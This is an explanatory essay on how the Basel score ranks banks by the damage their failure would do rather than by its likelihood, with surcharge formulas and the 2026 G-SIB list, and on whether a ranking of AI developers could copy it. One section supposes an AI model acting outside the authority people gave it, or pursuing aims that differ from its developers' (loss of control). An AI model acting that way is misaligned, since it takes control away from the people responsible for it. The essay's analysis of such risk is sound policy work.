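# Ranking banks and AI developers: damage if they fail versus likelihood of failure

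## What do impact and probability of failure mean for a bank and for an AI developer?

Every November, international regulators publish a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, designed the score behind the list. The score measures only the damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so a very safe bank can top the list while a small, reckless one does not appear.

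AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, could also do great harm to people who have no dealings with them. Whether a ranking of them should copy the bank list depends on what "impact" and "probability of failure" mean in each industry. Both terms are harder to define for an AI developer than for a bank.

### Probability, loss and their product

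The vocabulary comes from lending. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines the probability of default (PD) as the average percentage of borrowers in a rating grade that default within one year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the outstanding amount that the lender loses when a borrower defaults. The expected loss is PD times LGD times the amount outstanding. On a $1 million loan with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 40%, the lender expects to lose $8,000 a year, although in any one year it will lose either nothing or $400,000.

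Regulators later applied the same terms to the largest banks themselves, but changed the meaning of LGD. For a loan, it covers what the lender loses. In *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of its rulebook that governs the ranking, the Basel Committee uses a "system-wide" LGD, which covers the harm to the global financial system and the wider economy. This includes harm to other banks that lose money and firms that can no longer borrow. System-wide LGD is also called systemic impact, meaning the damage an organisation's failure would do to others, regardless of how likely the failure is.

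Expected impact, a term the US Federal Reserve uses in its white paper *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015), is systemic impact multiplied by the probability of failure. Two invented banks show how much a ranking can change depending on which quantity it uses.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in a year (PD) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Damage to others if it fails (system-wide LGD) | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
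| Expected impact per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of at least one failure in 30 years | about 26% | about 3% |

The two banks have the same expected impact, but Bank A ranks far above Bank B by PD and far below it by impact. The last row assumes that the yearly chance of failure stays constant and that each year is independent of the others. Bank B would most likely go thirty years without failing, so an observer could hardly tell from its record alone whether its yearly chance of failure was 0.1% or several times that.

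The Federal Reserve aims for equal expected losses across banks. If one bank's failure would cause twice the loss of another's, regulators should hold the first bank to half the other's probability of default, which they can do by requiring it to hold more capital. The Federal Reserve therefore also argues that a probability of default that is tolerable in an ordinary bank may be too high in a very important one. *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge* (Jiron, Passmore and Werman) calls this framework the theoretical foundation of the extra capital that the most important banks must hold. The theory behind the regime thus uses probability of default, although the ranking does not.

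### Why owners spend too little on safety

Left to themselves, a bank's owners would not bring its PD down that far. Much of the damage from a failure is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who made the decision. Suppose that if Bank B failed, its owners would lose 50 billion dollars and others would lose 1,000 billion. A new safeguard would cut the yearly chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.05% and cost the owners 100 million dollars a year. It would reduce everyone else's expected losses by 500 million a year, but the owners' by only 25 million. The owners would turn it down because it would cost them more than it saved them.

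The Basel Committee argues more generally that institutions that maximise their private benefits may rationally choose outcomes that are bad for the system as a whole. For example, capital absorbs losses, but a bank that holds less of it can put the freed resources into profitable investments, so the Committee says banks have an incentive to minimise the capital they hold. The hope of a government rescue makes this worse by creating moral hazard. Creditors who expect a rescue have less reason to watch what the bank does, and the bank has more reason to take risks.

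The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. A developer pays the full cost of a safeguard, but much of the benefit goes to potential victims who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Lawsuits and lost business would make the developer bear some of the damage from a disaster, but it can't lose more than it is worth, even if the damage is far greater.

### What follows from a place on the bank list

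A bank counts as a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) if its Basel score reaches a cutoff or if supervisors use their judgment to add it to the list. The score is based on the bank's size, cross-border business, ties to other institutions and complexity, and on how hard its services would be to replace. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created in 2009, publishes the list.

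Being on the list is expensive. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) sets out four consequences:

- The bank must hold a capital surcharge, extra loss-absorbing capital that rises with its score.
- It must meet a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity, partly with bonds that the authorities can write down or turn into shares when the bank is close to failing, so that investors take the loss and taxpayers do not.
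- It must take part in planning for its own orderly failure, and senior regulators regularly review whether the plan would work.
- Supervisors expect more of its risk management, its data and its internal controls.

The 2026 list has 29 banks, as it did the year before. JPMorgan Chase ranks first and is the only bank with a surcharge of 2.5%, as Gandel reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026). BNP Paribas moved up a category, from 1.5% to 2%, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to 1%. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), the FSB attributed the changes in scores largely to changes in the banks' activities, with complexity having the strongest effect. BNP Paribas's move therefore means that its failure would do more damage than before, and is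 no sign that its loans had gone bad or that its managers had grown careless.

### One kind of failure for a bank, several for an AI developer

Bad loans, fraud, a trading loss or a run by depositors can all leave a bank unable to meet its obligations, and it then either goes under or needs a rescue. In the Federal Reserve's model, a bank defaults if and only if its capital ratio falls to a fixed failure point. That is a simplification, since a bank can run out of cash while its books still show capital, but it gives "probability of failure" a clear meaning.

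For an AI developer the phrase could refer to at least five events.

Someone may misuse a model to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or building a weapon. The likelihood depends on how many people want to do this and how reliably the developer's refusals and monitoring stop them. The damage depends on how much more the attacker can do with the model than without it.

A model may also act outside the authority people gave it without a malicious user being involved. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature commonly separates misuse from misalignment, in which a model's own aims differ from what people intended. The paper finds a similar split in the developer xAI's safety framework, its published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. The framework's two major categories are malicious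 use and loss of control. Most definitions of loss of control describe people failing to constrain an autonomous system, but the paper argues for a wider one. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose some of it through mere disruption, from systems far below superintelligence and without any AI taking over. If this is right, the damage from this kind of failure ranges from a wrecked database to a catastrophe, and a single figure would hide most of that range.

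Another possible failure is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are enough to run the model. A thief can run the copy without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests. The likelihood of theft depends on the company's security, and most of the damage comes later, when somebody misuses the stolen copy. Security is a trait of the company more than of any model, which is one reason to rank developers rather than models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, similarly argues that regulation should address the risks from a developer's activities as a whole, including how it handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders.

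A long outage would hurt everyone who depends on the developer's service, and this is the failure that most resembles a bank's. A policy note by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examines how features of AI, such as market concentration and the uniformity of models, interact with familiar sources of systemic financial risk, including a lack of substitutes. If many firms rely on one model and cannot switch quickly, an outage stops them all at once.

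Finally, the company can go bankrupt. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht describes how talk of a "backstop" suggested that the US government might step in if OpenAI's finances faltered. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that no bailout was being considered. Leicht thinks that AI developers still have a strategic interest in seeming too big to fail. Zhang's *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?* applies the bank criteria of size, interconnectedness and critical function directly to AI developers. But insolvency is a poor guide to the other four events, because a developer could go bankrupt without its models having hurt anyone, or stay profitable after one of them had helped a terrorist.

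The comparison with banks depends mainly on the first two, misuse and unauthorised action. These could do the most serious harm to people with no stake in the company, and bank regulation has no ready-made way to measure them.

Each type has its own likelihood and its own damage, so a developer's expected impact is a sum:

expected impact = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + …

where p is the yearly chance of one type of failure and d the damage it would do. (Where one failure leads to another, as when theft leads to misuse, the sum must count the damage only once.) Take a developer with a 10% yearly chance of an outage that costs others 2 billion dollars, and a 0.1% chance of a misuse disaster that costs them 500 billion. The outage contributes 0.2 billion a year and the misuse 0.5 billion. Better servers would shrink the first term and leave the second as it was. And a ranking by impact alone would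 have to settle which damage to count, the worst case or some combination, before it could begin. The bank list never faces that choice. Misuse can also happen many times a year, at every scale, which makes its "probability" really a set of frequencies, one for each size of harm.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm from systemic risks (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). It is unclear how good these estimates can be, because nobody has data on catastrophic misuse of AI comparable to what the Federal Reserve used to relate banks' capital to their probability of default. The Federal Reserve had the returns of the 50 largest US bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014, and even then its estimates were least certain for the rarest and largest losses.

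The word "systemic" also means different things in the two fields. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) quotes the Bank for International Settlements, which defines systemic risk as a disruption of financial services that starts with damage to the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. The paper offers the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard as an equivalent for AI. This is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster. The two definitions are not quite equivalent, because the banking one requires part of a system to break down. A single attack carried out with the help of one model could kill many people while every AI company kept working normally.

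### Three purposes of a ranking

What a ranking ought to contain depends on its use, and there are three uses that people tend to run together.

One use of a ranking is to decide who bears duties. The EU's AI Act places substantial risk-management obligations only on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and capabilities on a par with the most advanced models are central to the test. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) objects that a test based on capability alone would cover a model even if near-perfect guardrails kept it from posing systemic risk, and reads the Act as requiring that the model actually exhibit such risk. The objection has some merit, but if good guardrails released a developer from its duties, they would also release it from the duty to keep those guardrails in place. Potential damage therefore looks like the more natural measure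 for deciding who is covered.

Another use is to decide how much supervision each company gets. A supervisor with fifty examiners has to divide them among companies. If two banks are equally important but one is well run and the other badly run, most people would send more examiners to the badly run one, and that requires some view of how likely each bank is to fail.

The third is to inform the public. Customers, journalists and job applicants mostly want to know how responsibly a company behaves, and a list ordered by impact does not show this. It may also mislead people. Creditors can take a bank's high rank as a sign that the government would rescue it, and the Basel Committee counts such perceived guarantees among the problems these banks create. If an AI developer ranked first on an impact list, the public could see the ranking as an accusation, or the company could use it as an advertisement.

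Writers on technology and AI have already begun to borrow from bank regulation. Basis Point Insight's *The Rise of Tech Companies and Global Financial Stability Risks* credits Carl Öhman and Nikita Aggarwal with the phrase "Systemically Important Technological Institutions", which they used in 2020 for the largest technology firms. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, to the systems that AI companies run internally, so that faster growth in capability automatically triggers stronger safeguards. Its three metrics cover computing power at risk, hours spent on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and the robustness of the model's alignment, so together they measure both the scale of the danger and the quality of the precautions.

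Rankings come in two kinds. The Basel score ranks banks by the damage their failure would do, while ratings such as the AI Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute and those from SaferAI, also a non-profit, grade how well AI developers manage risk. Should a ranking of AI developers measure only impact, as the bank list does, or safety practices too?

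## How does the Basel score leave probability out, and why?

A bank's Basel score is roughly its share of the world's large-scale banking. The Basel Committee takes 13 figures for each bank, divides each one by the total for a sample of large banks, and averages the results. The bank's capital surcharge depends on that average. No step in the calculation depends on how well the bank is run. The theory behind the surcharge uses probability of default (PD), so regulators have to make an assumption about PD to leave it out of the score.

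### From a bank's figures to its score

The sample contains the world's 75 largest banks, any bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and any others that national supervisors add. A bank with 3% of the sample's total on some measure scores 300 basis points on it (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The Basel Committee sorts the measures into five categories, each worth 20% of the final score. The table shows the calculation for an invented bank, Bank C, which holds securities for many investors.

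| Category | Bank C's share of the sample total, in basis points | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 300 | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad 400, liabilities abroad 300 | 350 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms 250, debts to them 200, securities issued 300 | 250 |
| Substitutability | Securities held for clients 1,200, payments 600, underwriting 300, trading volume 300 | 700, cut to 500 |
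| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives 200, hard-to-value assets 100, securities held for trading or sale 150 | 150 |
| **Average** | | **310** |

In most categories the measures count equally. In the substitutability category, custody (looking after clients' securities) and payments count twice as much as underwriting and trading volume, which gives Bank C 700 points. The Committee caps this category at 500 because it found in 2013 that the category affected the scores of banks dominant in these services more than intended.

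A bank needs 130 points to count as a G-SIB, and each surcharge level, or bucket, covers a range of 100 points. Bank C scores 310 points, which puts it in the second bucket, so it must hold a surcharge of 1.5%. Without the cap, it would have scored 350 and had to hold 2%.

The percentage applies to the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. If Bank C's total is 800 billion euros, it must hold an extra 12 billion in common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

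Suppose Bank C's managers replace 50 billion euros of loans to sound companies with 50 billion to struggling property developers. The bank is now more likely to fail, but its total exposures are the same, so it still scores 310 and keeps its place in the ranking. Its surcharge stays at 1.5%, though the amount in euros may rise if the new loans carry higher risk weights.

Because the score is a share, a bank's score can also rise without the bank growing, if the rest of the sample shrinks. In 2011 the Basel Committee planned to fix the sample totals for three-year periods, so that a bank's score would fall in proportion if it shrank. By 2013 it had decided to update the totals every year.

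### The 2026 list

The Financial Stability Board's November 2026 list, which Portfolio reproduced in full, sorts the 29 banks as follows. The score ranges come from the Basel Committee's rules, but the Committee notes on its page about the scores that supervisors can use their judgment to put a bank in a different bucket from the one its score implies.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
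| 5 | 530 and above | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

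The Committee created the top bucket, which is intentionally empty, to discourage the largest banks from growing further. If a bank reached it, the Committee would add another bucket above it with a surcharge of 4.5%. The 2026 surcharges take effect in January 2028, and for American banks the Federal Reserve sets the actual requirement, as Gandel reported.

Banks rarely move far. The same 29 have been on the list since 2023. In the 2025 list, Bank of America and ICBC moved up a bucket and Deutsche Bank moved down. The Financial Stability Board (2025) attributed these changes largely to the complexity of the banks' business.

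### Where the rules exclude probability

The Basel Committee excludes likelihood in two places in its rulebook. The first is the definition of systemic importance, which it describes as the impact of a bank's failure "rather than the likelihood that a failure could occur". The Committee compares this to loss given default (LGD) as opposed to probability of default (PD).

The second is the provision that lets supervisors override the score. Without limits, supervisors could use it to account for worries about a particular bank. The Committee requires overrides to be rare, well documented, and based on the impact of a failure rather than the riskiness of the bank. A supervisor could argue that a major restructuring has made the usual figures misleading, but not that the bank's managers are reckless. The Committee is also warier of leniency than of strictness from a bank's own supervisor, who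 needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it.

The same provision bars supervisors from considering the quality of a country's resolution framework, its laws and plans for winding up a failed bank in an orderly way. This exclusion leaves out a factor that affects damage rather than probability, because a good framework reduces the harm once a bank has failed. The Committee therefore measures something closer to the harm a failure would do before this safeguard takes effect.

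Many commenters on the Basel Committee's 2011 proposal objected to this and asked for a lower surcharge for banks with a credible resolution plan. The Committee refused because countries were still setting up their resolution regimes and because it expected the failure of a G-SIB to pose disproportionate risks in any case. It said it could reconsider once there was verifiable progress. In the meantime, national supervisors could set a higher surcharge for banks without a credible plan.

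Other commenters wanted the measures themselves to account for risk. A few proposed measuring size by risk-weighted assets, so that a trillion euros of safe government bonds would count for far less than a trillion euros of risky loans. The Committee kept total exposures because it wanted this measure to reflect only a bank's size.

The line was harder to draw for funding. The Committee's 2011 proposal included a wholesale funding ratio, which shows how far a bank relies on borrowing in financial markets instead of on ordinary depositors. Market lenders can withdraw quickly, so a high ratio makes a bank easier to topple, and it also means that trouble at the bank spreads further. Some members of the Committee wanted to keep the ratio for both reasons. The Committee replaced it with the value of the securities a bank has issued, after complaints that the ratio looked like a new liquidity rule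 and did not fit the method used for the other measures. (The Federal Reserve later put short-term funding into a second score of its own.)

In 2018 the Basel Committee reviewed the framework and kept its basic structure. It added a measure of trading volume and began counting banks' insurance subsidiaries, but it did not add a measure of risk.

### How the surcharge follows from impact alone

The score alone does not determine how much extra capital a bank should hold. To set that amount, the Basel Committee relied partly on what it calls the expected impact approach, which, like the Federal Reserve's approach, aims for equal expected losses.

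The derivation starts by setting the expected impact of the G-SIB equal to that of a reference bank, the most systemically important bank that is not a G-SIB:

PD of G-SIB × LGD of G-SIB = PD of reference bank × LGD of reference bank

Jiron and colleagues suggest thinking of the reference bank as the most important one that the authorities would allow to fail without extraordinary help. Its expected impact is thus the level that society is prepared to accept. Dividing both sides by the G-SIB's LGD gives the PD that regulators can tolerate:

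PD of G-SIB = PD of reference bank × (LGD of reference bank ÷ LGD of G-SIB)

If the reference bank has a 1% chance of failing in a year and the G-SIB's failure would do four times the damage, the G-SIB's chance must fall to 0.25%.

The next step is to find out how much capital that takes. In its 2015 white paper the Federal Reserve looked at the yearly profits and losses of the 50 largest US bank holding companies, each as a percentage of the company's risk-weighted assets. It then fitted a curve to the worst 5% of these results:

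result = 2.18 × ln(percentile) − 4.36

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At the first percentile the logarithm is zero, so the result is −4.36, meaning that in one year out of a hundred a bank loses at least 4.36% of its risk-weighted assets. At the 0.5th percentile the result is −5.87.

A bank's cushion is the capital it holds above the Federal Reserve's fixed failure point. A bank with a cushion of 4.36% has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and with a cushion of 5.87% the chance is 0.5%. On this curve, each halving of the PD takes about 1.51 percentage points more capital.

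Putting the two steps together gives the surcharge:

surcharge = 2.18 × ln(LGD of G-SIB ÷ LGD of reference bank)

A bank whose failure would do twice the damage needs half the PD, and the formula gives 2.18 × 0.693, or 1.51 points.

The formula uses only the ratio between two measures of damage, so the Federal Reserve does not need to know the capital ratio at which banks fail or how much capital the reference bank holds. More surprisingly, it does not need to know any bank's PD.

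This works because one curve describes every large bank. Two banks with the same cushion have the same PD, whoever runs them. The Federal Reserve defends this by arguing that the return on an asset should not depend much on who owns it, and that risk weights are meant to make equal amounts of risk-weighted assets about equally risky. So the framework assumes that each large bank is as likely to fail as any other until the surcharge makes it less likely to.

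### How much rests on judgment

The formula's result depends heavily on the choice of reference bank. JPMorgan Chase had a score of 473 in the white paper. The table shows the surcharge the formula would require of JPMorgan for each of four possible reference banks, with a range for the statistical error in the 2.18 figure.

| Reference bank | Its score | JPMorgan's surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 3 | 9.6–12.4% |
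| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 23 | 5.7–7.4% |
| The highest-scoring US bank that was not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.2–5.5% |
| A bank exactly at the cutoff | 130 | 2.5–3.2% |

The choice of reference bank changes the surcharge by several percentage points, while statistical error changes it by less than three even in the widest case. The Federal Reserve had an argument for each of the four reference banks, such as that Congress had used $50 billion as a threshold for stricter standards. The Federal Reserve chose a score of 130, which matched the international standard and was at the high end of what it considered reasonable. It then set the surcharge at 2.5%, near the bottom of the resulting range.

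The Federal Reserve also had to decide how damage relates to the score. The white paper assumes that doubling the score doubles the damage, although the Federal Reserve thinks damage rises faster than that. For instance, a bank that has to sell a large portfolio in a hurry pushes prices down more than one selling a small portfolio. If damage does rise faster than the score, the surcharges are too low for the largest banks.

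The Basel Committee acknowledged that its figures relied partly on judgment. Its models also included estimates of G-SIBs' funding subsidy and of the economic costs and benefits of more capital. The models gave surcharges of about 1% to 8%, mostly between 2% and 4%, and the Committee chose a range of 1% to 2.5%.

The Basel Committee also notes that the expected impact approach assumes policymakers are risk-neutral. A risk-neutral policymaker treats a bank with a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage the same as one with a 0.1% chance of doing $1,000 billion. Most people would probably worry more about the second, since a loss that size could cause a depression. A policymaker who shared that worry would demand a larger surcharge than the formula gives.

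### An attempt to fill the gaps

Jiron and colleagues, three economists and analysts at the Federal Reserve, made the most detailed criticism of the framework on its own terms. They point out that the Basel Committee never states the function that relates a bank's capital to its probability of default. The Committee also doesn't tie the score to a measurable loss, so nobody knows how much worse a failure at 400 points would be than one at 200. The framework fixes only the product of the probability of default and the loss from failure, which must equal the reference bank's expected impact.

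They also object to the buckets. On end-2018 figures, Wells Fargo scored 234 and China Construction Bank 224. Because the boundary lies at 230, Wells Fargo faced a capital surcharge of 1.5% and China Construction Bank one of 1%, while a bank that grew from 230 to 329 would have seen no increase. This gives banks near a boundary a reason to manage their figures.

Their remedy begins with an explicit PD function. They collected 2,404 yearly results from 351 banks around the world with more than $50 billion in assets, covering 1990 to 2018. They counted a bank as failing if it lost more than 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets in a year, which would use up a buffer that Basel requires of all banks. They then used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for events so rare that the data contain few or none of them. It fits a curve to the worst results alone and extends it to losses larger than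 most of those on record. The result is

PD = 0.075 × (1.42 + 0.167 × surcharge)^−3.57

With no surcharge, a bank has a 2.15% chance of failing in a year, and a 1% surcharge lowers that to 1.45%. Each further reduction of the same size requires more capital. Lowering the chance of failure from 1.5% to 1% takes 1.1 percentage points of capital, and lowering it from 1% to 0.5% takes 2.3.

Combined with the condition of equal expected impact, this gives

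surcharge = 8.5 × [(LGD of G-SIB ÷ LGD of reference bank)^0.28 − 1]

Huge losses are more common on this curve than on the Federal Reserve's, so the surcharges are higher, especially for the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

| Damage compared with the reference bank | PD allowed | Surcharge, Federal Reserve's formula | Surcharge, Jiron and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | one half | 1.5% | 1.8% |
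| 4 times | one quarter | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 10 times | one tenth | 5.0% | 7.7% |

A clustering method can replace supervisors' consensus in choosing the reference bank. For each measure, it finds the point above which banks no longer have close peers. Together, these points give a reference score of about 150. Standard Chartered, Toronto Dominion and UniCredit scored below that at the end of 2018, so they would have left the list.

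That leaves the damage itself, for which they offer two versions. In one, they choose the numbers so that the surcharges come out as close as possible to the existing ones:

surcharge = 8.5 × e^(0.1 + 0.0004 × (score − 150)) − 8.5

This removes the sudden jumps between buckets and makes the cap on substitutability unnecessary. It takes the existing surcharges as its target, so it can't show whether they are right. But working backwards from the surcharges shows what supervisors have implicitly assumed. JPMorgan's surcharge of about 2.5%, for example, makes sense if its failure would be roughly 2.6 times as damaging as the reference bank's.

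The other version estimates damage from share prices, using a measure called CoVaR. Here CoVaR is roughly the fall in the world's stock markets that goes with a very bad day for one bank's shares, scaled by the bank's market value. By this measure, JPMorgan's failure would be more than five times as damaging as the reference bank's, and JPMorgan's surcharge would rise from 2.5% to 5.81%. HSBC and Citigroup would go from 2% to about 3.5%, while ING would drop from 1% to 0.22%. Share prices are an imperfect guide because investors may expect a rescue, and a fall in the market is not the same as lost jobs. Jiron and colleagues do not claim that either version is necessarily correct.

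Even this remedy leaves out how likely any particular bank is to fail. Jiron and colleagues make the probability-of-default function explicit but apply the same one to every bank, so JPMorgan and a badly run bank with the same score would face the same surcharge.

### The reasons the Committee gave

The most basic reason is that the surcharge exists to deal with externalities. The Basel Committee gave this rationale for the whole regime in 2011, adding that existing rules did not fully address those externalities. A G-SIB differs from an ordinary bank in the damage its failure would do to others, so the score measures that damage.

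The externality explains why the score should include damage. But if two banks would do the same damage by failing, the more careless one has the larger expected impact because it is more likely to fail, so leaving probability out of the score needs a separate justification.

The Basel Committee says that other rules deal with the likelihood of failure. When banks complained in 2011 about how it counted derivatives, the Committee replied that controlling risk was the job of other parts of the Basel framework. Risk-weighted capital requirements make a bank with riskier assets hold more capital. Under Pillar 2, supervisors can also set further requirements for individual banks, which the Committee expects to cover dangers such as exposure to interest rates or to a few large borrowers. A bank may not count the same capital towards both these requirements and the surcharge. Many countries also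 run stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession.

This is a good reason if the other rules work. The Federal Reserve's formula gives the size of the shortfall if they don't. If two banks, D and E, would each do twice the damage of the reference bank, each holds a surcharge of 1.51 points. Bank D is typical. Bank E lends carelessly in ways that the risk weights miss, and at any level of capital it is three times as likely to fail as Bank D. Its expected impact is therefore three times the accepted level. Bringing it down to that level would take another 2.18 × ln 3, or about 2.4 points, which is more than Bank E's whole surcharge. If its supervisor notices and adds 2.4 points under Pillar 2, that makes up the shortfall. If not, the ranking won't reveal the mistake, because it leaves out the likelihood of failure.

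It is hard to tell how much large banks differ in risk, because their results would vary by chance even if they all ran the same risk. But in the data that Jiron and colleagues collected, the worst 7.5% of results, nearly all of them losses, came from only 80 of the 351 banks, which averaged a little over two bad years each. A rough calculation suggests that if bad years had struck at random, well over a hundred banks would have had at least one. Slumps must explain part of this concentration, since they last several years and hit some countries harder than others. Even so, the pattern fits badly with the idea that every large bank has the same chance of a bad year.

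So the case for ignoring probability in the ranking depends mostly on rules outside the ranking. Anyone who wants to copy the Basel score for another industry has to check whether that industry has similar rules.

The Basel Committee also prefers simple indicators. It argues that a broad set of them is more robust than a model or a handful of market prices and covers more aspects of systemic importance. The Committee publishes the totals and cutoffs and expects banks to disclose their figures, so outsiders can recalculate the scores and a bank can see what it would have to change to lower its surcharge.

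That is an advantage over an estimate of the probability of default, which would require a model that banks could dispute, but the advantage is more in transparency than in accuracy. In 2011 the Basel Committee described its indicators as approximate proxies and said the measurement of systemic importance was at an early stage. The Committee did use models of default to decide how large the surcharges should be in general, including a Merton model, which infers a bank's chance of default from its share price.

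### Reasons one can infer from the design

The Basel score may also leave probability out to avoid circularity, because the surcharge is meant to lower a bank's PD. Suppose the score measured expected impact, and a bank whose failure would do twice the reference bank's damage added 1.51 points of capital. Its PD would halve, and its expected impact would fall to the reference bank's level. It would then no longer qualify for a surcharge, but if it gave up the extra capital, its PD would double again. A score that measures only damage avoids this problem because it does not change when the bank raises capital.

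The argument is sound, but it is only a reason not to use a bank's current PD. Regulators could instead estimate the PD each bank would have with the capital required of all banks, before any surcharge. The Federal Reserve's derivation also starts from a pre-surcharge PD, but it uses the same one for every bank.

Including likelihood would also weaken banks' incentive to become less systemically important, which is what the Committee wants from G-SIBs. Under the present score, a bank can lower its surcharge only by changing the scale or nature of its business. If the score included likelihood, a bank could instead persuade its supervisor that it was less likely to fail. Under the Federal Reserve's formula, a bank that would do twice the damage but was judged half as likely to fail would owe no surcharge. Every large bank would try this, because persuading a supervisor is easier than shrinking.

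Estimates of PD also tend to fall in good times, when losses are low and share prices high. A surcharge based on them would shrink during a boom, which is when banks take on the loans that later go bad. The Basel Committee gave a similar reason for scoring banks by their share of the total. It wanted to capture the structural side of systemic importance rather than the cyclical side.

Publishing a ranking by PD might also be dangerous. Depositors who saw their bank at the top of an official list of the banks most likely to fail would have good reason to withdraw their money, which could cause the failure. The Committee did not raise this in its 2011 replies to comments. It would be a strong objection to publishing such a ranking, but not to supervisors using one privately.

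Finally, there are hardly any failures to learn from. Governments have repeatedly rescued the most important banks, so Jiron and colleagues had no defaulted G-SIBs in their data and had to use large losses as a stand-in. The Federal Reserve faced the same difficulty because rescues during the 2007–08 crisis held down the losses in its data. It assumed that this roughly offset the effect of later reforms, which should make large losses rarer, but it could not quantify either effect. Failed companies also dropped out of the sample before their final losses could count, so the data understate how often very large losses occur.

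With so little evidence, regulators can estimate one curve for large banks as a group, but they can say much less about any single bank. Evidence about damage is also scarce, because nobody has measured the damage from the uncontrolled failure of a present-day G-SIB. Still, it is easy to agree on a rough order for damage. Few people would dispute that the failure of JPMorgan Chase would do more harm than that of Toronto Dominion, but it is much harder to say which of the two is more likely to fail.

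## Which supervisors combine impact with probability, and how?

Regulators in several fields assess both how likely an institution is to fail and how much damage its failure would do. Some multiply the two, some put them on the two axes of a grid, and some record them in separate columns of one register. The United States has several of these arrangements. In one case, an insurer went to court over whether a regulator had to consider likelihood.

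### A second score for American banks

Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015), an American bank that reaches 130 points on the Basel score (method 1) must also calculate a method 2 score. Each score gives a capital surcharge, and the bank must hold the higher one. The Federal Reserve expected method 2 to give the higher surcharge in most cases. Method 2 replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding (money a bank borrows for short periods from financial firms and other large lenders).

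This kind of funding makes a bank more likely to fail and makes its failure more damaging. Suppose a bank pays for long-term loans partly with money it borrows overnight from investment funds. If the funds begin to doubt the bank, each has a reason to withdraw its money before the others do. The bank must then sell assets within days at whatever price it can get, and the losses can make it fail even if the assets would have paid out in full over time. These sales also push down the price of similar assets at other banks, which spreads the damage.

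Several commenters supported the new measure in 2015 because they thought short-term funding was more closely correlated with the probability of failure than substitutability was. The Federal Reserve instead justified it by calling such funding "a key determinant of the impact" of a bank's failure. This kept method 2 in line with the expected impact derivation, in which the score represents only damage. But the Federal Reserve's explanation of the measure starts with runs, which make a bank more likely to fail, so the score also partly reflects the likelihood of failure.

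Other commenters said liquidity rules already covered the danger, and one argued that no reasonable amount of capital could stop a run. The Federal Reserve replied that capital keeps lenders confident and absorbs losses if they withdraw anyway. It also pointed to a gap in the main liquidity rule, which lets a bank offset money it owes next week against money it is owed next week. If a bank borrows 50 billion dollars overnight and lends it overnight to a hedge fund, the two loans cancel out under the rule. But if the bank's lenders withdraw, it has to stop lending to the hedge fund, which may then have to sell assets quickly.

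Since 2015 the funding score has been a ratio:

funding score = 350 × (short-term wholesale funding ÷ risk-weighted assets)

The numerator weights funding by its source and by the time until repayment. The following table shows an odd effect of dividing by risk-weighted assets, using two invented banks of the same total size. The last row uses a formula that the Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026.

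| | Bank F | Bank G |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term wholesale funding (weighted) | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets | $1,000 billion | $750 billion |
| Funding score since 2015 | 52.5 | 70 |
| Funding score under the 2026 proposal | 34.5 | 34.5 |

Bank F has the riskier assets and the lower score. If it made its loans riskier still, its funding score would fall further.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) would remove this effect by multiplying the amount of funding by a fixed number, so Bank F and Bank G would score the same. The dollar amount shows how much a bank might have to sell quickly, which is closer to measuring the damage, while a ratio shows how heavily it relies on lenders who may withdraw suddenly, which is closer to measuring how easily it could fail. On this indicator, the proposal therefore moves method 2 towards measuring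 impact alone.

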